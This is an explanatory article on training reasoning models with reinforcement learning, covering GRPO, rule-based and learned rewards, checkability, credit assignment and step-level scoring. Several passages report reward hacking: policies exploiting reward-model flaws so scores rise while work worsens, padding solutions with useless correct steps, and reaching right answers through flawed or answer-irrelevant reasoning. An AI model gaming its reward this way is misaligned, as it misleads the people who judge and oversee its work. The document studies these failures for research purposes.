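# Training reasoning models on tasks without checkable answers, and partial credit for partly correct reasoning

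## How reasoning models are trained with rewards, and what makes a task checkable

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives a final answer. Developers start with a model that can already continue text fluently and train it further by reinforcement learning. The model answers many questions, a procedure scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This method has brought its largest gains in mathematics and programming, where a computer program can compare an answer with a key or run code against tests. Much of what people want from language models, such as essays and medical advice, has no such test, and researchers are still working out how to score this work well enough to train on it.

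The choice of score matters more than it used to because reinforcement learning has grown from a finishing stage into a large part of the computation used to train a model. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, used about 5% as many processor-hours for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, the initial training on bulk text. In *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Nathan Lambert (2026) puts this ratio above 170% for Beam, an October 2026 model.

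### The policy and its update

Researchers call the model being trained the policy. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It generates a response by sampling one token at a time from these probabilities, and sampling again usually produces a different response. The policy is therefore a probability distribution over responses, and training shifts probability from some responses to others. Only sampled responses receive a score, so training has to work with responses the policy already produces at least occasionally.

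The rule for moving probability is the policy gradient. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of his textbook on the subject, writes it as a product of two factors, here for a whole response:

change in parameters ∝ Ψ × ∇ log π(response | prompt)

The gradient, the factor on the right, is the direction to move the model's parameters (its billions of adjustable numbers) to make the sampled response more likely. Ψ is a single number for how good the response was. The update makes the response more likely when Ψ is positive and less likely when Ψ is negative, and its size is proportional to the magnitude of Ψ.

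The raw reward is a poor choice for Ψ. With rewards of 0 and 1, wrong answers would never be penalized, and on an easy question the update would strengthen whatever the policy happened to sample. Algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, roughly the expected reward, and use the difference, which is called the advantage. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), for years the standard algorithm for language models, takes its baseline from a second network, usually about as large as the policy, that learns to predict the reward from a partial response. The *DeepSeek-R1* paper (2025) adds that this prediction is especially hard for long reasoning, where the later part of a response may revise or contradict the earlier part.

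Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek did away with the second network in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Their algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to the same question and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. If r_i is the reward of response i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean) / std

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the rewards in the group.

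Suppose the policy answers one question eight times and gets it right twice. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, so the mean is 0.25. The reward for a correct response is 0.75 above the mean, and the reward for a wrong one is 0.25 below it. The variance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8 = 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.433. Dividing each difference from the mean by the standard deviation gives an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73 for a correct response and −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58 for a wrong one. Before rounding, the eight advantages sum to zero, as they do in every group.

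The same arithmetic gives other values when the policy succeeds more or less often:

| Correct out of 8 | Mean | Std | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 or 1 | 0 | none or 0 | 0 or none |

A rare success is strongly reinforced, and a rare failure is discouraged equally strongly. When all eight responses receive the same reward, none differs from the average, so the question contributes nothing to the update. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that such groups are common even when the scoring is correct. DAPO, a later variant of the algorithm, discards these groups. Another variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division by the standard deviation.

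When the reward comes only at the end, GRPO gives every token in the reasoning and the final answer the same advantage. The full objective also limits how much a single update can gain by changing the probability of a response, and it penalizes distance from a reference model, a frozen earlier copy of the policy. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the first version of its model, for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 responses per question.

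### Learned rewards and rule-based rewards

This training method works the same way wherever the reward r_i comes from. Before reasoning models, the reward usually came from human opinion. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI describe how they used reinforcement learning from human feedback. They first trained a language model on demonstrations by hired labelers. The labelers then ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict these preferences. Finally, they used PPO to train the policy to get high scores from the reward model.

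A reward model of this kind gives each response a single score, r, and predicts that a labeler will prefer response A to response B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). A difference of 1 corresponds to a probability of about 73%. Since the formula uses only the difference, adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the predictions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) concludes that comparisons can identify only relative rewards. A high score means that people would probably prefer the response to another one, but it may still be wrong. The labels are also noisy. OpenAI's labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

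In *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented training recipe, Lambert and colleagues kept the objective of training from human feedback but replaced the reward model with a short program. They named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The program gives a fixed reward, 10 points in their runs, if the response is verifiably correct and nothing otherwise. Half of the roughly 30,000 training prompts were mathematics problems, for which the program extracted the final answer and compared it with the known one. The other half were instructions with a constraint attached, and each type of constraint had its own test. The resulting models improved on all three targeted benchmarks. On grade-school mathematics, the program's reward alone worked better than adding a reward model's score to it, though the researchers tested only one such combination.

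Tülu 3 still used PPO and treated RLVR as a short final stage. DeepSeek made RLVR prominent by building a whole reasoning model with it. To train R1-Zero, DeepSeek took a pretrained model, skipped the usual training on worked examples, and applied GRPO with two equally weighted rule-based rewards, one for a correct answer and one for placing the reasoning between designated tags. Accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

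*DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons for using rules where the company could have used a learned reward model. The main one is reward hacking: over a long training run, the policy drifts toward responses that exploit flaws in the reward model, so that the score rises while the work gets no better or gets worse. Retraining the reward model to close such gaps takes a great deal of computation, and it complicates the whole process. (The paper repeats these objections when it explains why an attempt to score individual steps failed.)

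The DeepSeek-R1 paper supports its claim that learned reward models are prone to reward hacking with one training curve. As the policy trained against a reward model for helpfulness, its reward rose while its performance on programming-contest problems fell. This shows that hacking is a real danger when the reward measures general helpfulness, but it is weak evidence about learned rewards in general. DeepSeek still used reward models to train the final R1 model, which also trained on tens of thousands of general prompts, including writing tasks. It used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final stage, because longer exposure risked hacking.

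Practitioners have since come to much the same preference. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical handbook, recommends rule-based rewards wherever a task allows them, because a program costs almost nothing to run, returns the same score every time, and is hard to game "when the proxy equals the goal." That condition matters because a matching final answer is a proxy for having solved the problem, and programs that compare answers make errors of their own, such as rejecting 0.5 where the key has 1/2.

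### What makes a task checkable

A task is checkable if a program can use a trusted reference, such as an answer key or a set of tests, to decide whether a response is correct. Much of the work is in preparing the reference and the procedure for comparing responses with it. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay by the AI researcher Jason Wei, gives the example of competition mathematics, where checking an answer is trivial for anyone with the key. Wei claims more generally that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. By verifiable he means that people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result tracks quality closely, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. He offers this "law" as an interpretation of the field's history and presents no measurements. Rewards of 0 and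 1 lack the last of these properties because they give every wrong answer the same score.

A verifier is the procedure that decides the reward. A checker is a verifier that follows fixed rules, such as comparing two numbers or running a test suite. A judge is a language model that scores the response, with or without a reference to compare it with. *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) describes a recipe that uses both. It uses exact matching for problems with one fixed answer, execution for code, and trained models that predict whether a freely worded answer means the same as the reference. A reference makes judging easier, but a judge that has one is still not a checker, because its verdict comes from a trained network that can make errors no written rule accounts for.

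Five tasks show how checkability runs out by degrees.

Tasks with *a numeric answer* are the simplest to check. DeepSeek's training set contained 26,000 mathematics questions whose answers were numbers, expressions or equations. The model had to put its answer in a designated place, and a program compared it with the reference answer and returned 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

*A program with tests* is almost as easy to check. The tests replace the answer key, and any program that passes them earns the reward, however it works. Tests cover only some of the possible inputs, so the reliability of a pass depends on their quality. For contest problems whose official tests were not public, DeepSeek had a language model write programs that generate test inputs. DeepSeek then discarded tests that known-correct solutions failed and kept those that caught known-faulty ones.

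Written proofs are not checkable in this sense. DeepSeek left them out of its training data "because it is difficult to determine their correctness." Comparing a proof with one in a textbook is unreliable, because a valid proof may take a different route and share hardly a line with it, while an invalid one can resemble it closely. A program can verify every inference if the proof is written in a formal language such as Lean. But Gupta and Joshi point out that Lean certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement, which may not express the intended problem.

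Whether a program can check *medical advice* depends on the form of the question. DeepSeek's set of 22,000 multiple-choice science questions included some on health and medicine, and a program can mark those by comparing the chosen letter with the correct one. A patient who describes several symptoms and asks what to do needs a reply that gets the facts right, conveys the right urgency and leaves out nothing important. A physician could write a reference reply, but other good replies would differ from it in wording, order and emphasis. A reply can also get the facts right but convey the wrong urgency. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) argues that a single deterministic criterion cannot capture open-ended work because such work has many valid forms and can partly succeed on several dimensions.

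*An essay* usually has no reference answer. Two excellent essays on the same question may defend opposite conclusions. Even an essay's factual statements are slow to check, and Wei notes that verifying them can take longer than writing the essay.

Tasks fall outside this category for two reasons. In some cases, a trusted reference exists but no program can match responses against it. Examples are the textbook proof, the physician's reply, and a one-sentence factual answer that people can phrase in many ways. A judge that holds the reference may be able to make the comparison instead. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that this worked about as reliably as rules when answers were a phrase or a sentence long, but did not carry over well to long-form writing. In other cases, such as the essay, no reference exists, so someone first has to define what a good response would contain. *From Holistic Evaluation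 to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of scoring by rubrics (lists of criteria), treats this as the harder situation.

Published methods often do not distinguish between tasks that lack a rule-based checker and tasks that lack a reference answer. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) observes that one line of work avoids rule-based checkers, for example by rewarding the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer, but still assumes that a correct answer has been supplied. Such methods can extend training to tasks where a program cannot match answers to a reference, but they do not help when nobody can write the reference.

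Rewards from a checker therefore leave open what happens to partly correct reasoning when only the final answer is scored, and whether developers can make training reliable when no program can decide what is correct.

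## What a final-answer reward does with partly correct reasoning

With a final-answer reward, GRPO gives every token of a response the same advantage. A positive advantage strengthens any wrong turns and padding along with the step that solved the problem, while a negative one weakens the whole response, including the correct steps. Working out which steps were responsible for the outcome is called credit assignment, and a single score for the whole response doesn't solve it.

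### One score for very different responses

*CAPO* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compares four responses that a model wrote to the same question during training. In the question, Mary and Jenna each roll a 20-sided die. Mary wins if her number is a factor of Jenna's, and Jenna wins if her number is a factor of Mary's. The task is to count the rolls in which both win. Each number must then divide the other, so the two are equal, and the answer is 20.

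If the four responses formed one group, the mean reward and the standard deviation would both be 0.5, which gives these advantages:

| Reasoning | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows that the numbers must be equal and counts 20 pairs | 20 | 1 | +1 |
| Notes that the numbers must be equal, then counts the numbers that have some other factor in the range | 20 | 1 | +1 |
| Shows that the numbers must be equal, then counts the integers from 1 to 20 as 20 − 1 | 19 | 0 | −1 |
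| Divides the rolls into primes, squares and other composites and adds up irrelevant counts | 50 | 0 | −1 |

The response that answered 19 needed only one more correct line, but it gets the same −1 as the hopeless attempt that answered 50. The muddled response with the right answer gets the full reward, even though it rules out 1, lists the 19 numbers from 2 to 20, and then gives their count as 20. The update reinforces this error as strongly as it reinforces the sound proof.

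The longer a response is, the more correct steps a final-answer reward can penalize when the answer is wrong. *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to find the first error in failed attempts at mathematics problems, and more than 60% of these errors came after the 50th step.

Correct early steps do not always help much, though. The same researchers took 334 problems that a small model had failed in all of 128 attempts. When the model started again from the beginning, it solved 40 of them at least once. When it restarted just before its first error, keeping the correct steps, it solved 31. It solved 80 when the restart also included a corrected version of the faulty step, which the model had written with access to the reference solution. On many of these problems, the model lacked the next step, and a negative advantage does not show what that step should have been.

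### How good steps gain probability without a score of their own

Three of the four dice responses contain the observation that the two numbers must be equal. Two of those have an advantage of +1 and one has −1, so on balance the update makes the observation more likely. The faulty subtraction appears only in a response with −1. This illustrates the main reply to the complaint about credit assignment, which is that one response is weak evidence about which steps were good, but over many samples the steps that tend to lead to right answers become more likely, even though nobody scores them.

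Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turn this reply into a theorem about GRPO. For a given question, let p be the probability that the policy's reasoning is sound. Let α be the probability that sound reasoning ends in the right answer, and β the probability that flawed reasoning does. The average reward is then pα + (1 − p)β. Subtracting it from α or β and dividing by the standard deviation σ gives the average advantage of each kind of response in a large group:

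sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

flawed reasoning: −p(α − β) / σ

As long as α is greater than β, the first is positive and the second is negative, so sound reasoning becomes more likely on average.

Suppose that 30% of responses reason soundly and that 90% of those reach the right answer, as do 20% of the flawed ones. The average reward is 0.41, and its standard deviation σ is 0.49. Every right answer gets an advantage of +1.20 and every wrong answer gets −0.83, whatever the reasoning behind it. But sound responses are usually right, so they average +1.00, while flawed ones are usually wrong and average −0.43.

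The algebra works for any feature of a response, such as a particular step or habit. If responses with the feature reach the right answer more often than responses without it, the feature becomes more likely, even if it didn't cause the success. Wen and colleagues use this argument to explain why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew longer during training. If long responses are right more often than short ones, the update makes long responses more likely, even on simple problems where the extra length may serve no purpose.

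Wen and colleagues also tested whether sound reasoning increases in practice. Models trained with final-answer rewards do better on the first attempt, but when each model gets hundreds of attempts at a problem, the starting model often catches up with or overtakes the trained one. Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the starting model's successes after repeated attempts were lucky, so they counted a problem as solved only if at least one attempt had both the right answer and sound reasoning. An 8-billion-parameter model checked the reasoning in each response several times. By this measure, the trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examinations at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The advantage was less apparent on two other mathematics benchmarks and absent on a benchmark with many physics problems. Repeated checks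 of the same response sometimes disagreed, but the result on the two examinations held even when every check had to find the reasoning sound.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) supports the idea that this training makes good steps more dependable. Yang compared 20 released models with the models their developers had trained them from. One test used 40 physics problems that the starting model solved in one to four of eight attempts and the trained model solved more often. Language models looked for the step that made the difference and found 26. All 26 also appeared in other responses by the starting model. In 17 cases, the starting model had written the step in responses that went wrong, but had not carried it through. Training had apparently taught it to finish reasoning that was already partly right.

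Training on final answers can improve a model's accuracy without improving its internal representation of mistakes. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a 1-billion-parameter model through 13 checkpoints of this training. They planted arithmetic errors in its solutions and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect the errors from the model's internal activity. First-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, but the errors became no easier to detect. The accuracy gain was small, so there may have been little internal change to find.

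Wen and colleagues' theorem depends on two conditions that often fail. The group must contain both right and wrong answers, which is unlikely on long tasks and impossible when the policy never succeeds. Sound reasoning must also reach the right answer more often than flawed reasoning. When the two rates are close, lucky guesses keep most of their reward.

### Long tasks and groups with no right answer

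Consider a task with ten subproblems, all of which the policy must solve to get the final answer right. If it solves each with probability 0.8, independently of the others, it solves all ten with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The probability that all eight responses in a group fail is (1 − 0.107)⁸, or about 40%. The policy learns nothing from such a group. The results change quickly with the length of the task and the success rate:

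| Subproblems | Chance of solving each | Average number solved | Chance of solving all | Groups of eight with no success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 9 | 35% | 3% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 8 | 11% | 40% |
| 20 | 0.8 | 16 | 1.2% | 91% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% | 99% |

In the last row, the policy solves half of the subproblems on average, but about 99% of its groups provide no learning signal. Even where learning is possible, the reward discards much of the information in the responses. With ten subproblems and a 0.8 chance of solving each, the policy solves exactly nine in 27% of its responses. These near misses are two and a half times as common as full successes, but they receive the same zero reward as responses that solve none.

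*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) tested this pattern with tasks of adjustable length. In one, the model had to solve a series of independent arithmetic puzzles and got a reward only if it solved them all. The number of samples standard GRPO needed to learn the task grew exponentially with the length of the series. On mathematics problems with a success rate near zero, GRPO made no progress, while the researchers' method, which rewards intermediate results, did.

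Groups with no success are common in ordinary training too. On the olympiad-level problems that Yang and colleagues used for *InT*, more than 80% of groups had no right answer when training began. *GHPO* (2025), another proposal for training on hard problems, reports that a 7-billion-parameter model failed 52% of the problems in a different training set. Training continues because the remaining questions in a batch still produce an update, but it becomes less efficient, and noisier because the number of useful questions varies from one update to the next.

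Long tasks also run into the limit on response length. A response that reaches the limit before giving an answer gets zero reward, however good its reasoning. In Yang's comparison of released models, finishing in time accounted for 82% of the change in accuracy at limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. Some of the apparent improvement in reasoning under a tight limit therefore comes from a change in length.

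If the policy never samples a success, more training of the same kind doesn't help. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) describes a test of four algorithms on a task that the starting model never solved. Two of them assign credit to individual steps by sampling continuations from each step and counting how many succeed, so if every continuation fails, every step gets zero credit. The researchers trained these two about five times as long as the others, but none of the four ever solved the task. All four learned the task when the starting model already succeeded about 20% of the time.

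Learning to solve some hard problems doesn't necessarily help a model solve others. Yang trained an 8-billion-parameter model repeatedly on 60 hard physics problems and raised its solve rate on them from 10% to 28%, but its performance on 293 other hard problems did not change. The run was short, at most 60 updates, but the released models, some trained for much longer, showed a similar limit. Problems on which the starting model completed all eight attempts and got every one wrong contributed at most 2.1 percentage points to the net gain on any of the four test sets.

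### Right answers from wrong reasoning

The pressure toward sound reasoning is proportional to α − β, the difference between how often sound and flawed reasoning reach the right answer. In the earlier example, flawed reasoning succeeded 20% of the time. If it succeeds 80% of the time and nothing else changes, the average advantage falls from +1.00 to +0.19 for sound reasoning and rises from −0.43 to −0.08 for flawed reasoning. Flawed reasoning tends to succeed more often on questions with few possible answers, since a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

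How often right answers rest on wrong reasoning depends on the model, the questions and the judge. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a 32-billion-parameter model to examine right answers that three language models gave before further training. It found flawed reasoning behind 20% to 40% of them. *ContextRL* (2026) reports a lower rate for a model that works with images as well as text. In one pass through the training data, 20,600 of about 230,000 responses had a right answer with mistaken reasoning, which is 8.9% of all responses, or roughly 15% of those with right answers. These figures depend on how accurate the judges are, and Ding and colleagues found that many models are overcritical and object to trifles such as an unsimplified fraction.

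Studies disagree on whether training reduces the share of right answers that have flawed reasoning. When Wen and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model, the proportion of right answers with sound reasoning rose steadily from the first steps. After 180 steps, almost all the model's answers to easy training questions were right, but a substantial fraction of the responses still contained flawed reasoning. Ding and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model and saw the flawed share stay at about 30% while accuracy improved. This is compatible with the theorem, because if accuracy doubles and the flawed share stays the same, the number of sound solutions doubles along with the number of flawed solutions that reach the right answer.

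Ding and colleagues gave flawed responses with right answers the same negative reward as wrong answers. Accuracy rose more slowly at first than under the ordinary reward, but ended higher. They concluded that a policy that can't yet produce complete solutions learns something from being rewarded for flawed ones, but that this reward holds the policy back later in training.

Their own method therefore uses a form of partial credit. A sound solution gets +1, a wrong answer gets −1, and a right answer with flawed reasoning gets 0. While wrong answers outnumber sound solutions, the group's average reward is below zero, so a flawed right answer still has a positive advantage. Its advantage becomes negative once sound solutions outnumber wrong answers and the average rises above zero. In their experiments, the method reduced the share of flawed right answers and improved accuracy on three benchmarks,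 but it requires a judge that can find errors in reasoning.

A more basic problem is that the answer may not depend on the written reasoning at all. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 tasks, many of them puzzles. They cut its reasoning short at successive points and measured how much the probability of its final answer changed. They also removed the answer from the reasoning and tested whether a second model could work out the answer from what remained, without seeing the question. During training, the reasoning's influence on the answer fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and the second model's ability to find the answer from the reasoning alone fell on 17.

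By the end of training, the reasoning had almost no influence on the answer in 18 tasks. In tasks where both measures were low, training the model to answer directly improved accuracy about as much as training it to reason first. If the model gets the answer right whatever reasoning it writes, α and β are nearly equal, and a final-answer reward puts almost no pressure on the reasoning. But both measures rose reliably on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. They also rose when Yu and colleagues first trained the model on a small set of good worked solutions, or added both measures to the reward.

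## Scoring the individual steps of a solution

When only the final answer is rewarded, the algorithm has to infer from many samples which steps helped. Developers can also score the steps directly, so that training makes the sound steps of a failed attempt more likely and only the mistake less likely. The score of a single step is called a process reward, and a model trained to predict such scores is a process reward model. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes training labels that record whether a step is correct in itself from those that estimate how much it contributes to reaching the right answer.

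The main methods differ in what they need and in what they return:

| Method | Input besides the question and the steps | Output for a step |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | People who read each step | Right, wrong or neutral |
| Share of successful continuations | The final answer, and many sampled continuations | A number from 0 to 1 |
| Progress | The same shares before and after the step | A number from −1 to 1 |
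| Implicit rewards | Right-or-wrong labels for whole responses | A score for every token |
| A judge that marks errors | A general-purpose language model | A penalty if the step is wrong |
| Self-correction | A reference solution | A replacement for the first wrong step |
| Formal checking | A proof written in a language such as Lean | Error or no error |

### Human labels and sampled continuations

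Early studies relied on people to score the steps. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared feedback on final answers with feedback on individual steps in grade-school mathematics. Both produced about as many correct answers, and feedback on final answers took less labeling. But the researchers needed step labels, or a learned model that imitated them, to get the reasoning right as well. Their best system made reasoning errors in 3.4% of its solutions with correct answers, compared with 14.0% for the best earlier system.

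Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 labels on individual solution steps for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) and trained a model to predict whether each step is correct. When they used its scores to choose among many candidate solutions, the chosen solutions were correct for 78% of a set of competition problems, compared with 72% when they used a model that scored whole solutions. They did not train a policy on the scores. Gupta and Joshi report that about 20% of the labels in this dataset are wrong.

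Math-Shepherd, a method that Wang and colleagues published in 2024, replaces the labelers with sampling. It cuts a solution off after a given step, has a language model finish it several times, and counts how many of the continuations end in the right answer. The resulting share estimates

V(steps 1 to k) = P(right final answer | question, steps 1 to k)

which is also how *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines a step score. A process reward model then learns to predict these shares, so that developers don't have to sample continuations for every new response.

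This method doesn't need labelers, but it still needs an answer key so that a program can check which continuations succeed. A step's score also depends on the model that writes the continuations. A wrong step gets a high score if the model usually corrects the mistake later, and a correct step gets a low score when it leads toward a solution the model can't finish.

### Correct steps that make no progress

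The table follows one solution to the problem of finding the remainder when 7¹⁰⁰ is divided by 5. The success rates are invented but plausible. Before the first step, 40% of attempts succeed.

| Step | Correctness | Success share after the step | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 leaves remainder 2, so 7¹⁰⁰ leaves the same remainder as 2¹⁰⁰ | 1 | 0.6 | +0.2 |
| 7 is a prime number | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 2⁴ = 16 leaves remainder 1 | 1 | 0.9 | +0.3 |
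| 2¹⁰⁰ is 2⁴ multiplied by itself 25 times, so the remainder is 1 | 1 | 1.0 | +0.1 |

The second step is true but doesn't help solve the problem. It gets full marks for correctness, so a policy that earns a point for each correct step can keep gaining points by listing facts about the number 7. Its success share is 0.6, the same as for the useful step before it, because the share measures the whole solution so far. Only the change in the share, which is zero, reflects that the step added nothing.

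In *Rewarding Progress* (2024), Setlur and colleagues rewarded each step by how much it changed the chance of reaching a correct answer. They measured this change using continuations from a second policy, the prover. A very strong prover succeeds from almost any point in a solution and a very weak one always fails, so individual steps make little difference to the chances of either. Useful provers are between these extremes. In their reinforcement learning experiments, rewarding progress raised accuracy by more than 6% over a learned outcome reward and needed a fifth to a sixth as many samples.

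Progress is harder to measure than the success share because it is the difference between two noisy estimates. If the true share is 0.6 and each estimate uses ten continuations, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10), or about 0.15, for one estimate and 0.22 for the difference between two. The remark about prime numbers could easily appear to gain or lose as much as the first step really gained. Reducing the standard error of the difference to 0.05 would take about 190 continuations at each point, and a long solution has dozens of points. A learned scorer averages out some of this noise but adds other errors. Where a reference solution lists intermediate results, developers can avoid the sampling by rewarding the policy for reaching those results.

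### Scores from whole-response labels and from judges

PRIME, which Cui and colleagues describe in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025), produces a score for every token without any step labels. The researchers train a second language model to tell right responses from wrong ones. Its score for a response is the logarithm of a ratio: the probability this model gives the response, divided by the probability a frozen reference model gives it. Since the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, the logarithm splits into one term per token:

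score of a token = β × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the reference model)

Here β is a constant. A token that is twice as likely under the trained model gets +0.69β, and one that is half as likely gets −0.69β. The labels constrain only the sum of these terms, so credit may go to the wrong steps. But right-or-wrong verdicts are easy to get on checkable tasks, so developers can keep training the scorer on the policy's newest responses. Gupta and Joshi cite PRIME as evidence that a step scorer left unchanged loses accuracy as reinforcement learning proceeds.

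In CAPO, Xie and colleagues train no scorer at all. They ask a general-purpose language model to read a response once and list the steps that contain errors. Each token then gets

reward = 2 × (1 if the final answer is right, otherwise 0) − (1 if the token lies in a wrong step, otherwise 0)

In the dice problem from their paper, the attempt that needed one more correct line gets −1 for its faulty subtraction and 0 for everything before it. The muddled solution that happened to reach 20 gets +2 for its sound parts and +1 for its errors. Because the answer counts for more than the penalty, every token in a response with the right answer scores higher than any token in a response with a wrong one. To reduce the judge's mistakes, the researchers can collect several critiques and mark a step as wrong only if all of them, or at least half, identify it as an error. Requiring all of them means fewer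 correct steps are marked wrong, but more errors are missed.

When Xie and colleagues made the penalty for wrong steps too large, responses grew longer and the reward per token rose while accuracy fell. The policy had learned to write long runs of simple, correct steps. This is the same weakness as in the 7¹⁰⁰ example, but it arose during ordinary training.

### Replacing the first wrong step

A penalty makes a wrong step less likely but doesn't supply a better one. Yang and colleagues designed InT to supply it. The model compares its failed attempt with a reference solution, finds the first error, and writes a single step to replace it. The researchers discard any replacement that reveals the final answer. They then train the model to reproduce its own steps from before the error, followed by the new step, and run ordinary reinforcement learning afterwards.

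Most of the benefit depends on the reference solution. On the 334 problems the small model had never solved, 1.56% of continuations succeeded after a correction written with the reference solution, compared with 0.17% after a correction written without it and 0.07% after the original wrong step. After the full procedure, the model scored nearly 14 percentage points higher than the original on a benchmark of International Mathematical Olympiad-level problems.

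Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) give the model much more help in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*. In their tasks, a model must either derive a conclusion from stated premises or recognize that it doesn't follow. Ordinary GRPO tended to collapse early in training, when nearly all responses were wrong. Their method adds a complete correct derivation to every group, so there is always a success to compare with the failed attempts. They could do this because they generated the puzzles and so knew every derivation. InT also needs a reference solution, but it keeps the part of the policy's own reasoning that was already right.

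### Checking each step of a formal proof

A program can score the steps of a formal proof. A Lean proof is a sequence of commands, called tactics, that each transform what remains to be proved, and Lean reports which tactics contain errors. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, turn these reports into rewards. If the whole proof passes, every tactic scores 1. If it fails, the tactics before the first error get one fixed score, and the faulty tactic and everything after it get another. The later tactics count as failures even when Lean reports no error in them, because they build on an invalid step. They subtract the group's average success rate from each tactic's score and add the result to the usual GRPO advantage at the tactic's first token.

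They tested this on two theorem-proving models with 7 billion parameters, allowing 64 attempts per theorem. On MiniF2F, a benchmark of formalized competition problems, training improved the first model from 56.7% to 59.2% and the second from 57.2% to 57.8%. On ProofNet, which covers undergraduate mathematics, the first fell from 19.1% to 19.0% and the second rose from 17.7% to 18.5%. Training on step scores also beat training on the proof's overall result in most settings, but the gains are modest given that the scorer makes no logical mistakes.

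Part of the reason may be that Lean checks whether steps are correct but doesn't measure progress. This keeps false steps from being rewarded, but a pointless tactic that proves 1 + 1 = 2 still passes in any proof, and Kim and Yun's rule gives it the same score as a tactic that nearly finishes the argument.

*VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended formal checking to logic puzzles written in ordinary language. Each puzzle gives some facts and rules and asks whether a statement is true, false or unknown. The model writes an argument for each possibility and attaches Lean proofs to the arguments for true and false. Each argument gets its own reward and its own comparison with the group, and the resulting advantage applies only to that argument's tokens. The model can therefore get credit for a valid proof even if its response reaches the wrong verdict.

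On six benchmarks, three models improved by an average of 1.83, 6.39 and 5.00 percentage points over the strongest alternatives. The full system also lets the model repair a rejected proof up to three times when it answers, so the step rewards may account for only part of the gain. The method depends on translating the puzzle into Lean correctly, and the argument for "unknown" has no proof to check. Most reasoning, including most mathematical proofs, is written in ordinary language without such a translation.

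### Adding up step scores or taking the lowest

An algorithm that needs one reward per response has to combine the step scores, and the choice of formula changes what the policy learns. Suppose that a scorer gives 0.9 to a sound step, 0.1 to a wrong one and 1.0 to a sentence with nothing in it to dispute:

| Response | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three sound steps that solve the problem | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.73 |
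| The same solution with six true but useless steps added | 8.1 | 0.9 | 0.39 |
| Seven sound steps and one wrong one | 6.4 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| One empty sentence | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Summing the step scores rewards padding so strongly that a long solution with a mistake scores more than twice as high as a short solution without one. Taking the minimum or the product penalizes any mistake heavily, as a measure of correctness should, but gives the highest score to a response that attempts nothing.

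Adding up progress avoids the padding problem. In the example about 7¹⁰⁰, the changes add up to 0.6, which is the final success share of 1.0 minus the initial 0.4, and further remarks about prime numbers would not change the total. With an exact scorer, the total always equals the final result minus the starting chance of success. Summed progress therefore ranks the responses to a question exactly as a final-answer reward does, but it also divides the credit among the steps. With a learned scorer, the total depends on the scorer's last score, so the policy can gain from any ending the scorer overrates.

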